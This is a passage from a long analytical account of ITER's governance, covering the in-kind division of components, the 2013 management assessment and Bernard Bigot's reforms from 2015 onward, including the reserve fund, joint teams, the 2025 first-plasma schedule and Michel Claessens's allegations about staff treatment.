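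Europe probably paid for the transferred sectors, as the draft regulations of 2006 would have required, although none of these accounts names the payer. Nuclear Engineering International also reported in 2015 that agencies remained responsible for the cost when the central organization bought components on their behalf. If Europe did pay, it must have paid more than the sectors' official value. Two ninths of the negotiators' figure for the main vessel is about 27,600 units, or €57 million even at the high 2024 rate, while the Hyundai order was worth roughly €90 million at the exchange rate at the time.

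The transfer also shows that the members could move work between them when both sides wanted to. It gave the director-general direct control of a supplier, but he could not have imposed the transfer on Europe.

### Cable from six members

Superconducting cable for the magnets was divided among even more manufacturers. *Science* cited this as an example of inefficiency because six members made the cable for the toroidal field coils and each had to set up and qualify its own production. In 2012 and 2013, before sending Europe any cable for use in a coil, Russia sent a copper dummy and a 100-metre qualification length. The dummy let the winding team practise without wasting superconductor. *ITER Update* (2013) reports that two 415-metre production lengths left Moscow in June 2013 for La Spezia in Italy, where ten of the toroidal field coils were to be wound. China's order for the ring-shaped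 poloidal field coils was for 64 conductors, four of them dummies.

Even so, the work went fairly well. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by the middle of 2013 the six members had made more than 420 tonnes of strand for the toroidal field coils, about 90% of what the project needed. Cable is easier to divide among members than a vessel. Every member makes lengths to a common specification, and the central organization can test each length before anybody winds it into a coil. A Russian length doesn't have to fit exactly against a Korean one, as neighbouring vessel sectors do. Dividing the cable work duplicated effort, but it gave the members less to argue about than dividing the vessel did.

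The serious trouble came next, when Europe had to turn cable into poloidal field coils. Four of the six coils are too large to transport, so the plan was to wind them in a building on the site. The central organization authorised the purchase in 2009. Fusion for Energy then received only one bid, a joint offer from France's Alstom and Germany's Babcock Noell, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together* (2012). The agency rejected it because, unnamed sources said, the price was far higher than it expected. It planned to split the contract into seven parts and hold another tender.

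Contractors finished the winding building in December 2011. When a journalist from Nuclear Engineering International visited in May 2015, it held only a few boxes of conductor. Fusion for Energy may have been right to refuse an expensive bid, since the extra cost would have come out of its own budget. But the refusal also affected the assembly schedule, because assembly of the machine cannot start until the lowest coils are in place. The director-general could not accept the bid himself, because he could normally take over a purchase only with the agency's agreement.

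### A building that waited for its contents

Europe also had to provide the tokamak building, which was difficult to design without information about other members' components. The building has to support the machine and hold the pipes, cables and equipment around it. An engineer can't fix the position of an opening in a concrete wall without knowing what will pass through it, and under the 2006 allocation that included cooling systems from the United States and liquid helium lines from India.

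Fusion for Energy needed a building design before it could hire a construction company. The central organization couldn't supply one until the other agencies had provided data on the systems the building would house. Rem Haange, the central organization's technical director, told Scientific American that the process was badly behind when he arrived in 2011. "Not a single piece of data had been given by the domestic agencies," he said.

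The agencies were not necessarily being obstructive. An agency that hadn't finished designing its cooling system would not have known the final weight of its pumps or the routes of its pipes, and giving a rough figure early might have committed it to a design it later had to change. It also had little to gain from hurrying, since the delay to the building affected Europe first. Haange was speaking for the central organization, which was also partly responsible because it controlled the overall design and had to set the interfaces between components.

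To solve this, Haange set up a task force that worked through the building floor by floor, with a deadline for each. The task force expected to finish the design in March 2013, but Fusion for Energy had to invite bids for construction by the end of 2012 to keep to the schedule. Bidders would therefore have to price the building before its design was complete.

Science reported that disputes over the design halted work on the foundations in June 2013 and that construction didn't resume for eight months. However, the ITER Organization dates the first concrete for the tokamak complex's floor slab to late 2013, so the interruption may have been shorter or affected only part of the work. Either way, a contractor was already on site during the disputes. The building was Europe's contribution, so if another member's equipment needed a bigger opening, Europe would have to pay for the alteration unless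 it could get relief under the rules for design changes.

### One design change, from proposal to bill

The in-vessel coils show how a large change passed through this system. Plasmas like the one planned for ITER can release bursts of energy from their edge, called edge-localised modes (ELMs), which can damage the divertor. The central organization proposed controlling them with extra coils inside the vacuum vessel. The negotiators' allocation list did not include these coils, so no member had promised to supply them.

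Because the coils would change the baseline, the proposal went to the Council's Science and Technology Advisory Committee. In May 2013 the committee considered what could happen without ELM control, particularly if the divertor had a tungsten surface. It decided unanimously that the coils' benefits outweighed their risks, which it considered very modest, partly because operators could test the coils thoroughly before the machine became radioactive. The Council approved the coils and a tungsten divertor that November, according to the ITER Organization's *Council takes important decisions*.

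Approval of the design didn't settle who would pay for every change it required. New coils inside the vessel need supports, power and cooling, so they can affect components that other members have already agreed to build. An agency that has to alter one of these components may disagree with the central organization about how much credit the change deserves. The agency doesn't want to order the altered part until it knows who will pay, and the factory won't start making it without an order.

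If the two sides can't settle the matter, the member can take its claim for relief to the Council, and the engineers' original request becomes a dispute about public spending. The member has a delegate there, but so do the six other members, whose governments might have to contribute. If the only solution is a bigger total budget, any one of them can refuse.

The amounts were large enough to be worth disputing. Members of the European Parliament noted an estimate that Europe's contribution could rise by €290 million, or 4.4% of its approved budget, mainly because the scope of the components it had to supply had grown.

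Bigot thought this mixture of engineering and money was the project's central problem. He told Nuclear Engineering International in 2015 that there had been "confusion between the best technical solution and sharing of the cost". He said one discussion had gone on for six years without a definite answer, while the work that depended on it made no progress. He didn't identify the component in the published interview, so nobody can check the example against the project's records. He also had reason to stress the weakness of his post, because he had accepted it on condition that he have full authority over the project, and he was asking for a reserve fund to pay for changes. However, Iotti and Motojima, who disagreed about other things, both described a director-general with too little power.

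Six years is longer than a director-general's term, and it was most of the time the central organization had existed. An agency could let an argument run that long and still be acting reasonably from its own government's point of view. Bigot's interviewer put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, or nearly €17 million a month. If the members shared that in the usual proportions, each of them except Europe would pay about €1.5 million a month. A member facing a €10 million change could hold out for more than six months before its share of the delay cost more than the change, while the project as a whole would have lost more than €10 million in the first month.

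## What did the 2013 management assessment find?

The treaty requires an independent review of ITER's management every two years. In 2013 three American assessors concluded that the project had weak leaders, an unreliable schedule, and a Council that put off difficult decisions. Reviewers had made many of the same criticisms in 2009 and 2011, and little had changed.

### A schedule settled by negotiation

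In 2008 the members postponed first plasma from 2016 to 2018. At the Council meeting of November 2009, the European Union proposed another delay, to as late as 2021, according to Physics Today's *ITER collaboration defuses standoff* (2010). Europe's costs had at least doubled since 2006, while the other members' had risen less sharply. The other members objected because, as Steve Cowley, head of the British fusion programme, described their position, Europe had outbid Japan for the site and should now honour its offer. Evgeny Velikhov, a Russian physicist who soon became the Council's chair, told Vladimir Putin that Europe was "a weak link".

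Octavi Quintana Trias, who directed nuclear energy research at the European Commission, replied that Europe was making most of the components that set the pace of construction, so its delivery dates had to be realistic. In February 2010 the members provisionally settled on late 2019. They planned to save time by sharing mock-ups between countries, installing some components in a different order, and building more parts in parallel, although parallel work would make mistakes more expensive.

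The new date was a compromise between governments, closer to what the Asian members wanted than to Europe's proposal. Norbert Holtkamp, the central organization's principal deputy director-general, said the procurement bodies had 11,000 activities to synchronise. Even Europe's proposal proved too optimistic. By August 2013 the US Department of Energy was planning for first plasma in 2023, with another year in reserve, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

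In 2010, Osamu Motojima replaced Kaname Ikeda as director-general in what Science called a "management reboot". Physics Today reported that the members had agreed to let Japan fill the post a second time.

People already disagreed about how much power the job carried. European fusion scientists told Physics Today that the central organization could coordinate the contributors but had no authority over them. Gyung-Su Lee of South Korea, who chaired the Council's management advisory committee, rejected this as an excuse. He thought the organization had power and needed to provide leadership.

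Motojima inherited problems that the 2009 assessment had identified. The 2013 assessors found that these problems remained and that the Council had not acted on many of the 2009 recommendations. They blamed the Council's reliance on consensus, GAO reported. An Indian team had already raised many of the same issues in 2011. In March 2013 the management advisory committee held an extraordinary session on the schedule, only the second in its history, according to *ITER Update*.

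### The assessors and their report

The Council appointed William Madia as management assessor in 2013. He had directed two American national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, and he did the work through his firm, Madia & Associates. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names his two colleagues as Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of the US Department of Energy. GAO dates the assessment to October 2013. EU Reporter reported that ministers from the seven members had visited the site the month before and urged the central organization to propose a better management plan.

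The neutrality of an all-American team could be questioned. Department of Energy officials told GAO that their negotiators had pressed for regular assessments when the treaty was being written, and the department had been circulating papers on ITER's poor scheduling. But the Indian reviewers, who had no such connection, had reached many of the same conclusions.

Outsiders cannot easily check the assessors' method. The central organization never officially published the full report, according to *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020). Michel Claessens was the organization's press contact when the Council received the report. The assessors must have had access to staff or internal papers, because they described alternative schedules that employees had drawn up and senior managers had refused to adopt. Claims about morale and culture depend a good deal on how many people the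 assessors interviewed and which members those people came from.

The Council received the assessment at its meeting on 20 and 21 November 2013. It agreed with the findings and asked for an action plan by mid-January, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013). At an extraordinary meeting on 13 February 2014, it approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). The assessors had advised the Council to stop waiting for unanimity, but this vote was unanimous.

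The Council also restricted the report to its own members and a few senior managers. Robert Iotti, the Council's chair, told *Science* that people unfamiliar with the treaty might otherwise think the project was a major failure. Raffi Khatchadourian, a *New Yorker* journalist who had spent several months investigating ITER, then put the executive summary online. Because the Council's decision and the leak both came in February 2014, people often give the assessment that date.

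### Eleven recommendations

The assessors made 11 recommendations and intended the Council to adopt them together. They warned that the project would not improve significantly if the Council chose only a few, as it had after earlier assessments. The main recommendations were:

| Addressed to | What the assessors recommended |
|---|---|
| The project's leadership | Bring in a new director-general sooner; recruit leaders with experience of large projects; create a "project culture" and measure it with help from industry consultants |
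| The central organization | Cut the number of senior managers and delegate decisions; strengthen systems engineering; instil a nuclear safety culture; simplify the bureaucracy; develop a realistic schedule |
| The central organization and the domestic agencies | Align their interests, so that central staff see their own success as dependent on the agencies' success |
| The ITER Council | Debate difficult issues openly and decide them even without consensus; hold every member accountable for results |

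The assessors' complaint about "project culture" was that the central organization behaved too much like a research institute, where long debates slowed progress, good ideas went unheard, and nobody took ownership of important decisions. It can make sense in research to keep discussing a design for as long as somebody might improve it, but in construction a factory can't start work until somebody freezes the design. The assessors called the organization's decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented", as Bigot noted in *Pull together for fusion*.

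The assessors also criticized the leadership as "weak" and lacking urgency, and said the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to the passages of the summary that Physics Today quoted.

### Managers who would not change the schedule

The Council had approved the official schedule in July 2010. By 2013, some of the central organization's staff had prepared schedules they considered more realistic. The assessors found that senior managers insisted on keeping the official dates and that employees were not free to challenge them openly.

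Figures in Motojima's (2013) slides, *Status Report of the ITER Project*, support the assessors on this point. Motojima reported that the project had achieved about 92% of its forecast critical milestones up to June 2013, but only about 52% of the milestones in its reference schedule from August 2012 to August 2013. A forecast can move as work falls behind, so a project can meet most of its forecasts and still be very late. Iotti (2014), in *Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti*, told Congress that the project had simply rescheduled milestones that it missed.

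According to Motojima's slides, the reference schedule also did not reflect a 23-month delay to the tokamak complex, the group of buildings around the reactor. This made planning difficult for the domestic agencies. The US Department of Energy had intended to set a firm cost and completion date for its contribution in fiscal year 2007. By 2014 it was aiming for late fiscal year 2015, partly because it was still waiting for a credible international schedule.

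Keeping an outdated schedule is a common management failure, but at ITER, changing the date would also have reopened the members' dispute of 2009 and 2010. They had argued over a difference of a year or two, and each had then planned its budget and production around the compromise. That may help explain why managers were reluctant to tell the Council that the agreed date couldn't be met, but it doesn't excuse silencing the staff who had noticed.

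### Too many managers, too few systems engineers

ITER had too little systems engineering, the work of defining how the parts of a machine depend on one another and keeping their designs compatible as they change. *A Star in a Bottle* (Khatchadourian, 2014) describes this work from the office of Stefano Chiocchio, the head of design integration. Chiocchio had 28 people to look after a machine that will contain ten million parts. Designers in France, the agencies and their subcontractors were all changing the digital model at the same time, and his team had to find where their changes clashed.

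The tokamak building caused some of the worst trouble. Its walls must confine radioactivity, so in many places workers can't drill into them after construction. Designers therefore had to specify more than 80,000 steel plates that builders would embed in the walls to support equipment, much of which had no final design yet. The European agency, which was paying for the building, complained about the number of plates. The vacuum vessel's design called for certain features to be welded, but the Europeans chose bolts because they were cheaper. Chiocchio's team could do little more than try to persuade them.

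Chiocchio guessed that each day's delay to the building was beginning to cost close to a million euros. That is nearly twice the rate implied by the €200 million a year that Bigot's interviewer used in 2015. Both figures are rough, but a few more integration engineers would have cost little compared with the delays.

Although Chiocchio was short of engineers, the assessors called the management team inflexible and top-heavy and identified an entire level of managers that the organization could remove. They attributed part of the problem to a requirement that the nationalities of senior managers, and of the staff as a whole, reflect how the members divided the funding. "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," Iotti told Science.

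Under such a rule, a director-general who wants to abolish a senior post has to consider which member will lose it. This makes the organization harder to shrink or reorganize, and it obscures whether a post exists because the project needs it, though not every appointment is a bad one.

### A Council that waited for agreement

The assessors directed some of their strongest criticism at the Council. They found that political considerations often swayed its votes and that its insistence on unanimity had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. Iotti told Physics Today that they urged the Council to start behaving like a board of directors and take action.

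Decision-making by consensus let members block proposals, and it also kept some proposals from ever coming to a vote. US officials had written papers recommending, for instance, that the central organization develop a short-term schedule first and leave the long-term one until it had learned from the exercise. Other members gave some unofficial support, but the US officials didn't submit a formal proposal. They told GAO this was because earlier chairs had delayed substantive discussion of the slipping schedule and had run meetings mainly to obtain consensus.

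Iotti also testified that the Council's agendas listed many topics in no order of importance, and that the people preparing the meetings had not brought the hardest issues forward. In 2014 he began grouping uncontroversial items so that the Council could approve them all at once and spend its time on the disputes. This sensible reform needed no change to the treaty, and in principle any earlier chair could have introduced it.

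The relationship between the central organization and the agencies was also poor. They already had a joint forum, the Unique ITER Team, which the *2013 ITER financial statements* describe as a place for "airing every difficulty". But the assessors found that central staff did not act as though their success depended on the agencies. Jean Jacquinot, scientific adviser to the head of France's atomic energy commission, told *Science* that the organization and the agencies should work as a single team but did not.

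### Motojima's reply

Motojima accepted all of the recommendations and began responding before the Council had approved an action plan. In Washington in December 2013, he presented a reorganization that used much of the assessors' language. He appointed two chief engineers, one for the plant's systems and one for the core of the machine. He abolished the organization's bureau of international cooperation and said he would reduce the number of directorates by 30%. He also promised an annual work plan for 2014, which the central organization and the seven agencies would build from their detailed schedules. Experience with that plan was meant to inform a long-term schedule in June 2015.

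Motojima interpreted the criticism of his leadership differently from the assessors, who advised speeding up his replacement as director-general. In his slides, he placed project culture under the director-general's control and linked it to his request for more authority, but he did not mention the advice to replace him sooner. He later told Physics Today that containing costs had been one of his main priorities since 2010 and that he was now pushing through "dramatic changes".

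People who had dealt closely with ITER officials told Science that Motojima insisted on consensus and met daily with a small group of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. Motojima declined to comment, and Science did not name its sources, so their account is weaker evidence than the schedule figures he published himself.

The Council endorsed his reorganization only "temporarily" and asked for more justification. By July 2014 the central organization had cut its senior managers by about a quarter, and the Council was considering a cut of about half. The project had met nearly all its milestones in the first five months of the year, compared with about half before. Iotti warned that five months was too short a period to establish a trend. The project had also set these milestones only a few months earlier, which should have made them easier to meet.

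The Council formed a committee to find a successor to the director-general, whose term ran until mid-2015. Iotti saw little point in discussing an early departure until it had found one.

Iotti was more sympathetic to Motojima than the assessors were. He told Science that people could read the assessment as an indictment of the director-general, but that they should also consider the obstacles Motojima faced, some of which he could not control. Iotti had a stake in the matter, because he had helped oversee the project, and its overseers could take less of the blame if the fault lay in the treaty. He had attended Council meetings from 2007 to 2009, and he had served on its management advisory committee, for part of that time as chair, until he took over the Council.

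### Bad management or a bad model?

Still, Iotti's testimony is useful because he separated several causes that the assessment had treated together. He called the treaty one of the hardest problems, if not the hardest, because a government could block a design change that its agency couldn't afford. The poor relationship between the two sides therefore comes largely from the in-kind model. More courtesy might have reduced the acrimony, but the agency would still have lacked the money for the change.

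The treaty is less to blame for the lack of systems engineers. Motojima appointed two chief engineers and reorganized his departments within weeks of the assessment, which suggests he could have done so earlier. In-kind supply was a reason to build a large integration team at the start, because a central organization that receives parts from seven sets of designers has more interfaces to manage than one that hires a single contractor.

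Nationality rules, by contrast, follow from shared ownership. A government that contributed only cash could just as easily ask for its share of the senior posts. Unanimity is similar, since delegates can be cautious whether their governments contribute magnets or money, although ITER's members had a further reason for caution because they might have to build what they had voted against. The assessors evidently believed that the existing treaty allowed the Council to decide without consensus, so they treated unanimity at least partly as a habit.

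Some causes would have harmed the project however it was organized. Commodity prices rose steeply between 2005 and 2010. When the United States signed the treaty, it understood the design to be 80 to 90% complete, but officials later put it at about 40%, according to GAO. Even a single buyer would have struggled to price a machine that was less than half designed. Iotti compared ITER's overruns with those of two American projects, the National Ignition Facility, which is a laser fusion laboratory, and a plant for mixed-oxide nuclear fuel. Both were the first of their kind in the United States, and both went over budget although neither was shared among seven governments.

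### Evidence from the European agency

Ernst & Young's 2013 study of Fusion for Energy criticized the agency's cumbersome decision-making. It also found that the agency was "not fit for operation" when it gained its autonomy in 2007, according to Research Professional News. European Voice's *Oettinger aims to get ITER back on track* (2013) reported that the study held the agency's organizational structure partly responsible for the cost overruns. Europe had nevertheless given the agency responsibility for nearly half the project, including many of its most urgent components.

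This failure occurred inside one member, so Madia's team could not have fixed it by reorganizing the headquarters in France. In-kind contributions did not make it inevitable. Toshide Tsunematsu, a Japanese member of the Council, told Physics Today in 2010 that almost the same group of people had worked on ITER in Japan for 20 years and could persuade industry to offer reasonable prices. He said Europe had changed its arrangements between the design and construction phases and had since replaced the head of its agency. Europe's costs had at least doubled since 2006. Lee suggested that a member whose costs had risen by less than 30% over that period had made very good estimates, and that one whose costs had risen by more than 50% should look back at what it had done.

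Tsunematsu and Lee both had an interest in blaming Europe, because they were resisting its request for a later date. Europe was also responsible for the buildings and a large part of the vessel and magnets, so its agency had harder work than most. Even so, all seven agencies operated under the same in-kind rules, and their costs did not rise equally. Some of that difference probably came from the quality of the agencies.

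The members showed no interest in replacing the model. Iotti told Congress that amending the treaty was "virtually impossible". In 2014 the Council instead set up a working group of senior officials from the central organization and all seven agencies. The group was to find a way to make decisions jointly without amending the treaty, with the director-general still formally in charge.

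## What did the leadership change of 2015 alter?

Bernard Bigot agreed to lead ITER only after all seven members had accepted his plan to correct the faults that the 2013 assessors had identified, as he told a committee of the US Congress a year later. The Council endorsed the plan and appointed him at an extraordinary meeting on 5 March 2015, according to the ITER Organization's *Bernard Bigot is the new ITER Director-General* (2015). The assessors had wanted his predecessor, Osamu Motojima, replaced sooner, but Motojima left only a few months before the end of his term.

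Bigot already knew the project well. He had headed France's atomic energy commission, represented France in its dealings with ITER since 2008, and attended Council meetings from the start. In the ITER Organization's *An interview with ITER Director-General Bernard Bigot* (2015), he said that founding a college in Lyon had taught him to put one person firmly in charge. He also said that the Council had "fully empowered" him to make technical and financial decisions for the whole project, and that he considered the domestic agencies to be departments of ITER.

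The agencies were still legally separate bodies because the members had not amended the treaty. Each agency kept its own budget and superiors, and the members still owed components rather than money. Bigot's authority over the agencies depended on the members' cooperation. Franklin Orr, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, told senators that the changes would correct the management problems "if accepted fully by all the members", according to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015).

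Bigot could change how the central organization and the agencies worked together, but it was too late to rethink who built what, because most of the components already had a maker. By July 2015 the project had committed €7 billion to construction and manufacturing, he said in the ITER Organization's *A new director-general for a new phase* (2015).

### A board for arguments about design

The Council created an Executive Project Board to settle technical disputes between the central organization and the agencies. When the members agreed to it in March 2015, it consisted of Bigot and the seven agency heads. By April 2016 his two deputies also sat on it.

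In the past, disagreements about a design change could last months. Robert Iotti, who still chaired the Council, told Physics Today that the board should resolve most of them right away, because all the agencies would take part in the discussion. If an agency head still disagreed with the director-general, the Council would decide within what Bigot called "a very limited time frame".

The board was a sensible remedy for slow decisions. An agency head who objected to a change now had to defend the objection in front of six colleagues, some of whom might be waiting for the decision. But the board gave Bigot no new way to compel an agency that had lost the argument. Unresolved disputes still went to the Council, where members had long avoided outvoting one another.

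Fusion for Energy, the European agency, wrote in its *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* that the board was working well and had already allocated money for design changes. The agency's favourable view carries some weight, because it had borne much of the cost of late changes and had complained about them at length. Edmund Synakowski, who ran the US Department of Energy's fusion office, called the board a good idea in principle but wanted to see how it worked in practice.

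### Money for design changes

Bigot's reserve fund addressed who pays when the central organization changes a design. Previously, the director-general had very little money to spend at his own discretion and needed the Council's approval to use any other reserves. Fusion for Energy complained that until 2015 there had been no adequate mechanism for compensating agencies for such changes.

Suppose the central organization orders a change that costs the South Korean agency €10 million. Under the old system, the agency risked paying the whole amount. Now it can receive compensation from the reserve fund, which all seven members pay into. If they contribute in the usual proportions, South Korea pays about €0.9 million and Europe about €4.5 million, so the South Korean agency has much less reason to spend six months resisting. The central organization also has a reason to order fewer changes,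 because each one uses up part of a limited fund.

Bigot and Iotti would not disclose the fund's size, though Bigot said it would be "several percent" of the cost of ITER's components. If that meant 3 to 5% of the agreed value of the members' hardware, the fund would have held very roughly €125 million to €210 million at the 2010 rate, less than the €290 million increase once estimated for Europe alone. It could have settled many small disputes, but a few large changes would have exhausted it.

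The rules also limited the fund to cost increases that the central organization had caused by changing a design, so an agency whose factory had gone over budget for other reasons couldn't draw on it. Bigot told Congress that in 2016 independent reviewers had found the rules too narrow and recommended letting the director-general use the fund to reduce risks as well. Still, of the reforms, the fund came closest to correcting a fault in the in-kind model, because it separated some engineering decisions from the question of which government would pay for them, without requiring a new treaty.

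### One team for the buildings

Bigot described his plans for joint project teams in a comment in *Nature* in June 2015. He then explained them to EUROfusion, the European consortium of fusion laboratories, in an interview excerpted in the ITER Organization's *ITER Director speaks to EUROfusion*. A project team combined staff from the central organization, the agencies and, where necessary, industry, and it could make decisions within its own technical area. Bigot wanted less paperwork, fewer duplicated procedures and faster decisions. He thought only a few components were difficult enough to need such a team.

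The first joint team was for the buildings. It brought together 38 people from the European agency and 27 from the central organization, who had previously worked in two separate groups. By April 2016 there were also teams for the vacuum vessel and for cryogenics, the systems that keep the magnets cold.

The buildings team inherited a bad arrangement, under which Fusion for Energy had agreed to start building the tokamak complex with design data for only the first floor. The central organization was to supply the data for the other seven floors in stages during construction, but it missed the agreed dates and kept issuing changes. In June 2015 Bigot blocked all further changes affecting the buildings' design. In the second half of that year, Fusion for Energy finished the design of the three lowest levels and approved the fourth.

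The freeze probably did more than the joint team to produce this early progress. Sharing an office helps engineers find out sooner where a pipe will go, but a contractor can't rely on the drawings until people stop changing them. The freeze mainly restrained the central organization, which the director-general had always controlled, so Motojima would not have needed a reserve fund or new powers over the agencies to refuse many of the same changes. He would, however, have had to tell his own designers and some of the members that their improvements had come too late.

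Freezing a design makes it harder for engineers to use what they learn afterwards. Officials acknowledged this problem in the European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019) but considered the policy highly beneficial for managing the project. Nobody consulted for the evaluation, including staff, could name a major scientific or technical advance that Fusion for Energy should have adopted but had not.

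### Who got the senior posts

Bigot had two deputies instead of one from each member. He told the Council that he would fill the top posts with the best-qualified people regardless of nationality, and that only the choice of the two deputies would need its approval. "You can't ask me to manage this project properly and not do that," he told Physics Today.

The new structure addressed the top-heavy management that the 2013 assessors had criticized and the divided loyalties of the seven earlier deputies. The 2016 reviewers credited it and its "highly experienced senior managers" with much of the project's improvement. They were less satisfied with how the organization managed the rest of its staff. They recommended limiting most employees to two terms and using contractors for temporary peaks in work. They also recommended drawing up an inventory of skills, a surprising suggestion for an organization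 that had been recruiting specialists for nearly a decade.

The old deputies had the backing of their governments, so they could contradict the director-general without risking their careers, an advantage their critics rarely mentioned. The senior managers Bigot chose himself were less likely to obstruct him, but they may also have been less willing to bring him bad news.

### A date with no spare time

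Unlike the 2010 schedule, which had been a compromise between governments, the new one had to be based on the work required. Bigot postponed it from June to November 2015 because he didn't want to vouch for an estimate so soon after taking office. For eight months, the central organization worked with the agencies and suppliers on a plan that covered more than 200,000 activities. The Council then approved only the part for 2016 and 2017, with 29 milestones for measuring progress, and asked for an independent review of the rest.

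The 14 reviewers, chaired by Albrecht Wagner, a former head of the German physics laboratory DESY, reported in April 2016. *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Kramer, 2016) reports that they found the schedule logical and without significant omissions, 89% of the final design complete, and 24% of the components built by the members. The new schedule was an improvement on the one that the assessors had criticized in 2013.

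The reviewers confirmed December 2025 as the earliest possible date for first plasma. But the schedule contained no contingency, the spare time and money that planners set aside for problems they cannot yet identify, so the project could meet the date only if almost nothing went wrong in nine years. Because contingency was missing, the reviewers wrote, the estimates "cannot yet be considered to be reliable". They recommended adding a reasonable contingency after the central organization had done a first quantitative risk analysis.

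They also confirmed that the central organization would need another €4.6 billion. This didn't include the members' components, because each agency still controlled its own costs. In a draft document for Congress, the central organization extrapolated from European costs to estimate a total of €18 billion to €22 billion up to first plasma. Extrapolating from the American estimate gave €44 billion, which the draft called "highly inaccurate", partly because American contracts cost much more. Bigot's reforms had not given anyone the means to replace either estimate with an actual total.

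The Council told the managers to find a way to continue within the members' financial limits, according to Physics Today's *Report supports ITER’s delayed schedule but not its ballooning budget* (2016). Their solution was to build the machine in stages, each with only the parts needed for its own experiments. This reduced spending from 2017 to 2019 and let engineers test the machine before adding more, but it delayed the most important experiments. When the review came out, Kramer gave 2032 as the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, but the Council eventually adopted a plan with a 2035 start.

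The Council approved the updated schedule in June 2016, according to GAO, and FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* reports that the Council kept December 2025 as the date for first plasma. That November, the Council endorsed the full baseline *ad referendum*, so the governments still had to confirm it.

Two of the Council's most important members doubted that ITER would reach first plasma in 2025. In May 2016 the US Department of Energy told Congress that, judging by American experience with large projects, 2025 was not realistic and 2028 was more likely (Ambrose 2016, *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER*). The European Commission, which represents Europe on the Council, later considered it appropriate to allow a contingency of up to 24 months and 10 to 20% of the budget. That would have moved first plasma to as late as December 2027.

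Scheduling methods had improved more than the Council's decision-making. Bigot's staff could show how they had arrived at the 2025 date, and he told Congress that the plan had no contingency. The Council still adopted the earliest possible date as its official target, perhaps because a later one would have required governments to promise money for problems that might never occur.

### Meeting the milestones

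The project performed much better against its short-term targets. Between August 2012 and August 2013, it achieved only about half the milestones in its reference schedule. By 20 April 2016 it had met eight of the 29 new milestones, and by 27 April it had met ten, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council Review Group provides external validation of project progress* (2016). In June the Council noted that the project had reached every milestone due so far on time or early, though in April Bigot had mentioned minor delays to individual milestones that his staff had managed to offset.

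The improvement lasted for at least a few years. The European Commission found that Europe had met all its milestones due by the end of 2017, and that by November 2017 the project had completed half the physical construction needed for first plasma. Bigot later counted 32 milestones that the project had met on time, according to Science|Business' *ITER chief*.

He can't take all the credit for these results. Fusion for Energy also changed its leader in March 2015, when Pietro Barabaschi, who later became ITER's director-general, took over as acting director. Barabaschi introduced an action plan and tightened project control. In an average month of 2015, the agency completed 78% of its planned milestones, up from 63% the year before. The new milestones were also easier to meet than those set in 2010, because their dates came from a recent and more realistic schedule. A completed milestone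 shows only that work was finished, which is useful only if the work is good.

Outside evaluators generally praised Bigot but would not say the problem was solved. The US Department of Energy found the management improvements promising but wanted more time to see whether they would last. In the department's *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016), Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz supported the project on condition that it kept making progress, became more open about its risks, and adopted further reforms. According to GAO, one of these reforms was that the Council review performance and risk every six months. Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016) called the department's support a "tepid endorsement". European Commission officials wrote in 2019 that they saw some signs of progress, but that three years was a very short time to expect large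 improvements in a project of this size.

Relations between the central organization and the agencies improved more slowly than the milestone figures. The 2016 reviewers saw better collaboration but wrote that trust between the two sides "is still not deep", according to Kramer, whose magazine obtained their report. The Council's press release mentioned the improvement and a wish for "further strengthening", but left out the comment about trust and the warning that the dates and costs were not yet reliable.

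### Staff who were afraid to speak

Michel Claessens, who became ITER's head of communications in 2011, has made the most detailed case against Bigot's management. In *ITER*, a report addressed to European and French authorities and to the Council, Claessens (2021) wrote that Bigot dismissed him after 23 days in office and told him this had nothing to do with his competence. Claessens had expected that a new leader might replace him, but wrote that none of the permitted grounds for ending his contract applied. He evidently didn't leave at once, since the ITER Organization's *Visible progress in ITER, but still important issues to be resolved* (2015) still listed him as press contact that June.

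His more serious allegations concern what happened afterwards. Former colleagues told him that managers had altered data to make delays look smaller, changed contracts illegally, and dismissed dozens of employees, possibly unlawfully. They described an unofficial team that reported directly to Bigot and bypassed the normal line of management. One former executive said that fear ruled the organization and that Bigot had surrounded himself with "courtiers". Objecting was risky for employees because they were not entitled to French unemployment benefits if they lost their jobs.

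Claessens is not a neutral witness, because he had lost his job and believed that ITER's managers had later tried to silence him. Most of his sources are anonymous, and some of the messages he quotes came from strangers on the internet. The claim about altered delay data would matter most for judging Bigot's schedule, but Claessens offers no documents to support it.

He has better evidence about ITER's public statements. In July 2020 the central organization announced that the plant's 500 megawatts of heat would correspond to about 200 megawatts of electricity if it ran continuously and fed the grid. It didn't mention that, by Claessens's figure, the plant would need 300 megawatts of electricity to operate. The organization later removed the announcement from its website, and in October 2021 it told the French newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* that the plant's systems would obviously consume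 more energy than the plasma produced. On the day the newspaper's article appeared, Bigot told the French Senate that he hoped to see ITER produce ten times the energy it consumed. A few minutes later he put the efficiency at between three and five. In 2015 he had told EUROfusion that anyone explaining ITER to the public had to do so with "absolute honesty".

Dismissed employees can take their cases to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears disputes between international organizations and their staff. According to Claessens, security guards escorted ITER's head of personnel to her car on the day of her dismissal, and she won her case before the tribunal in 2018. In *Judgment No. 4272* (2020), the tribunal rejected another dismissed employee's complaint as "clearly irreceivable", meaning that it did not meet the conditions for a hearing, so the judges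 did not decide whether ITER had treated him fairly. Neither case can confirm or refute the claim that dozens of dismissals were unlawful.

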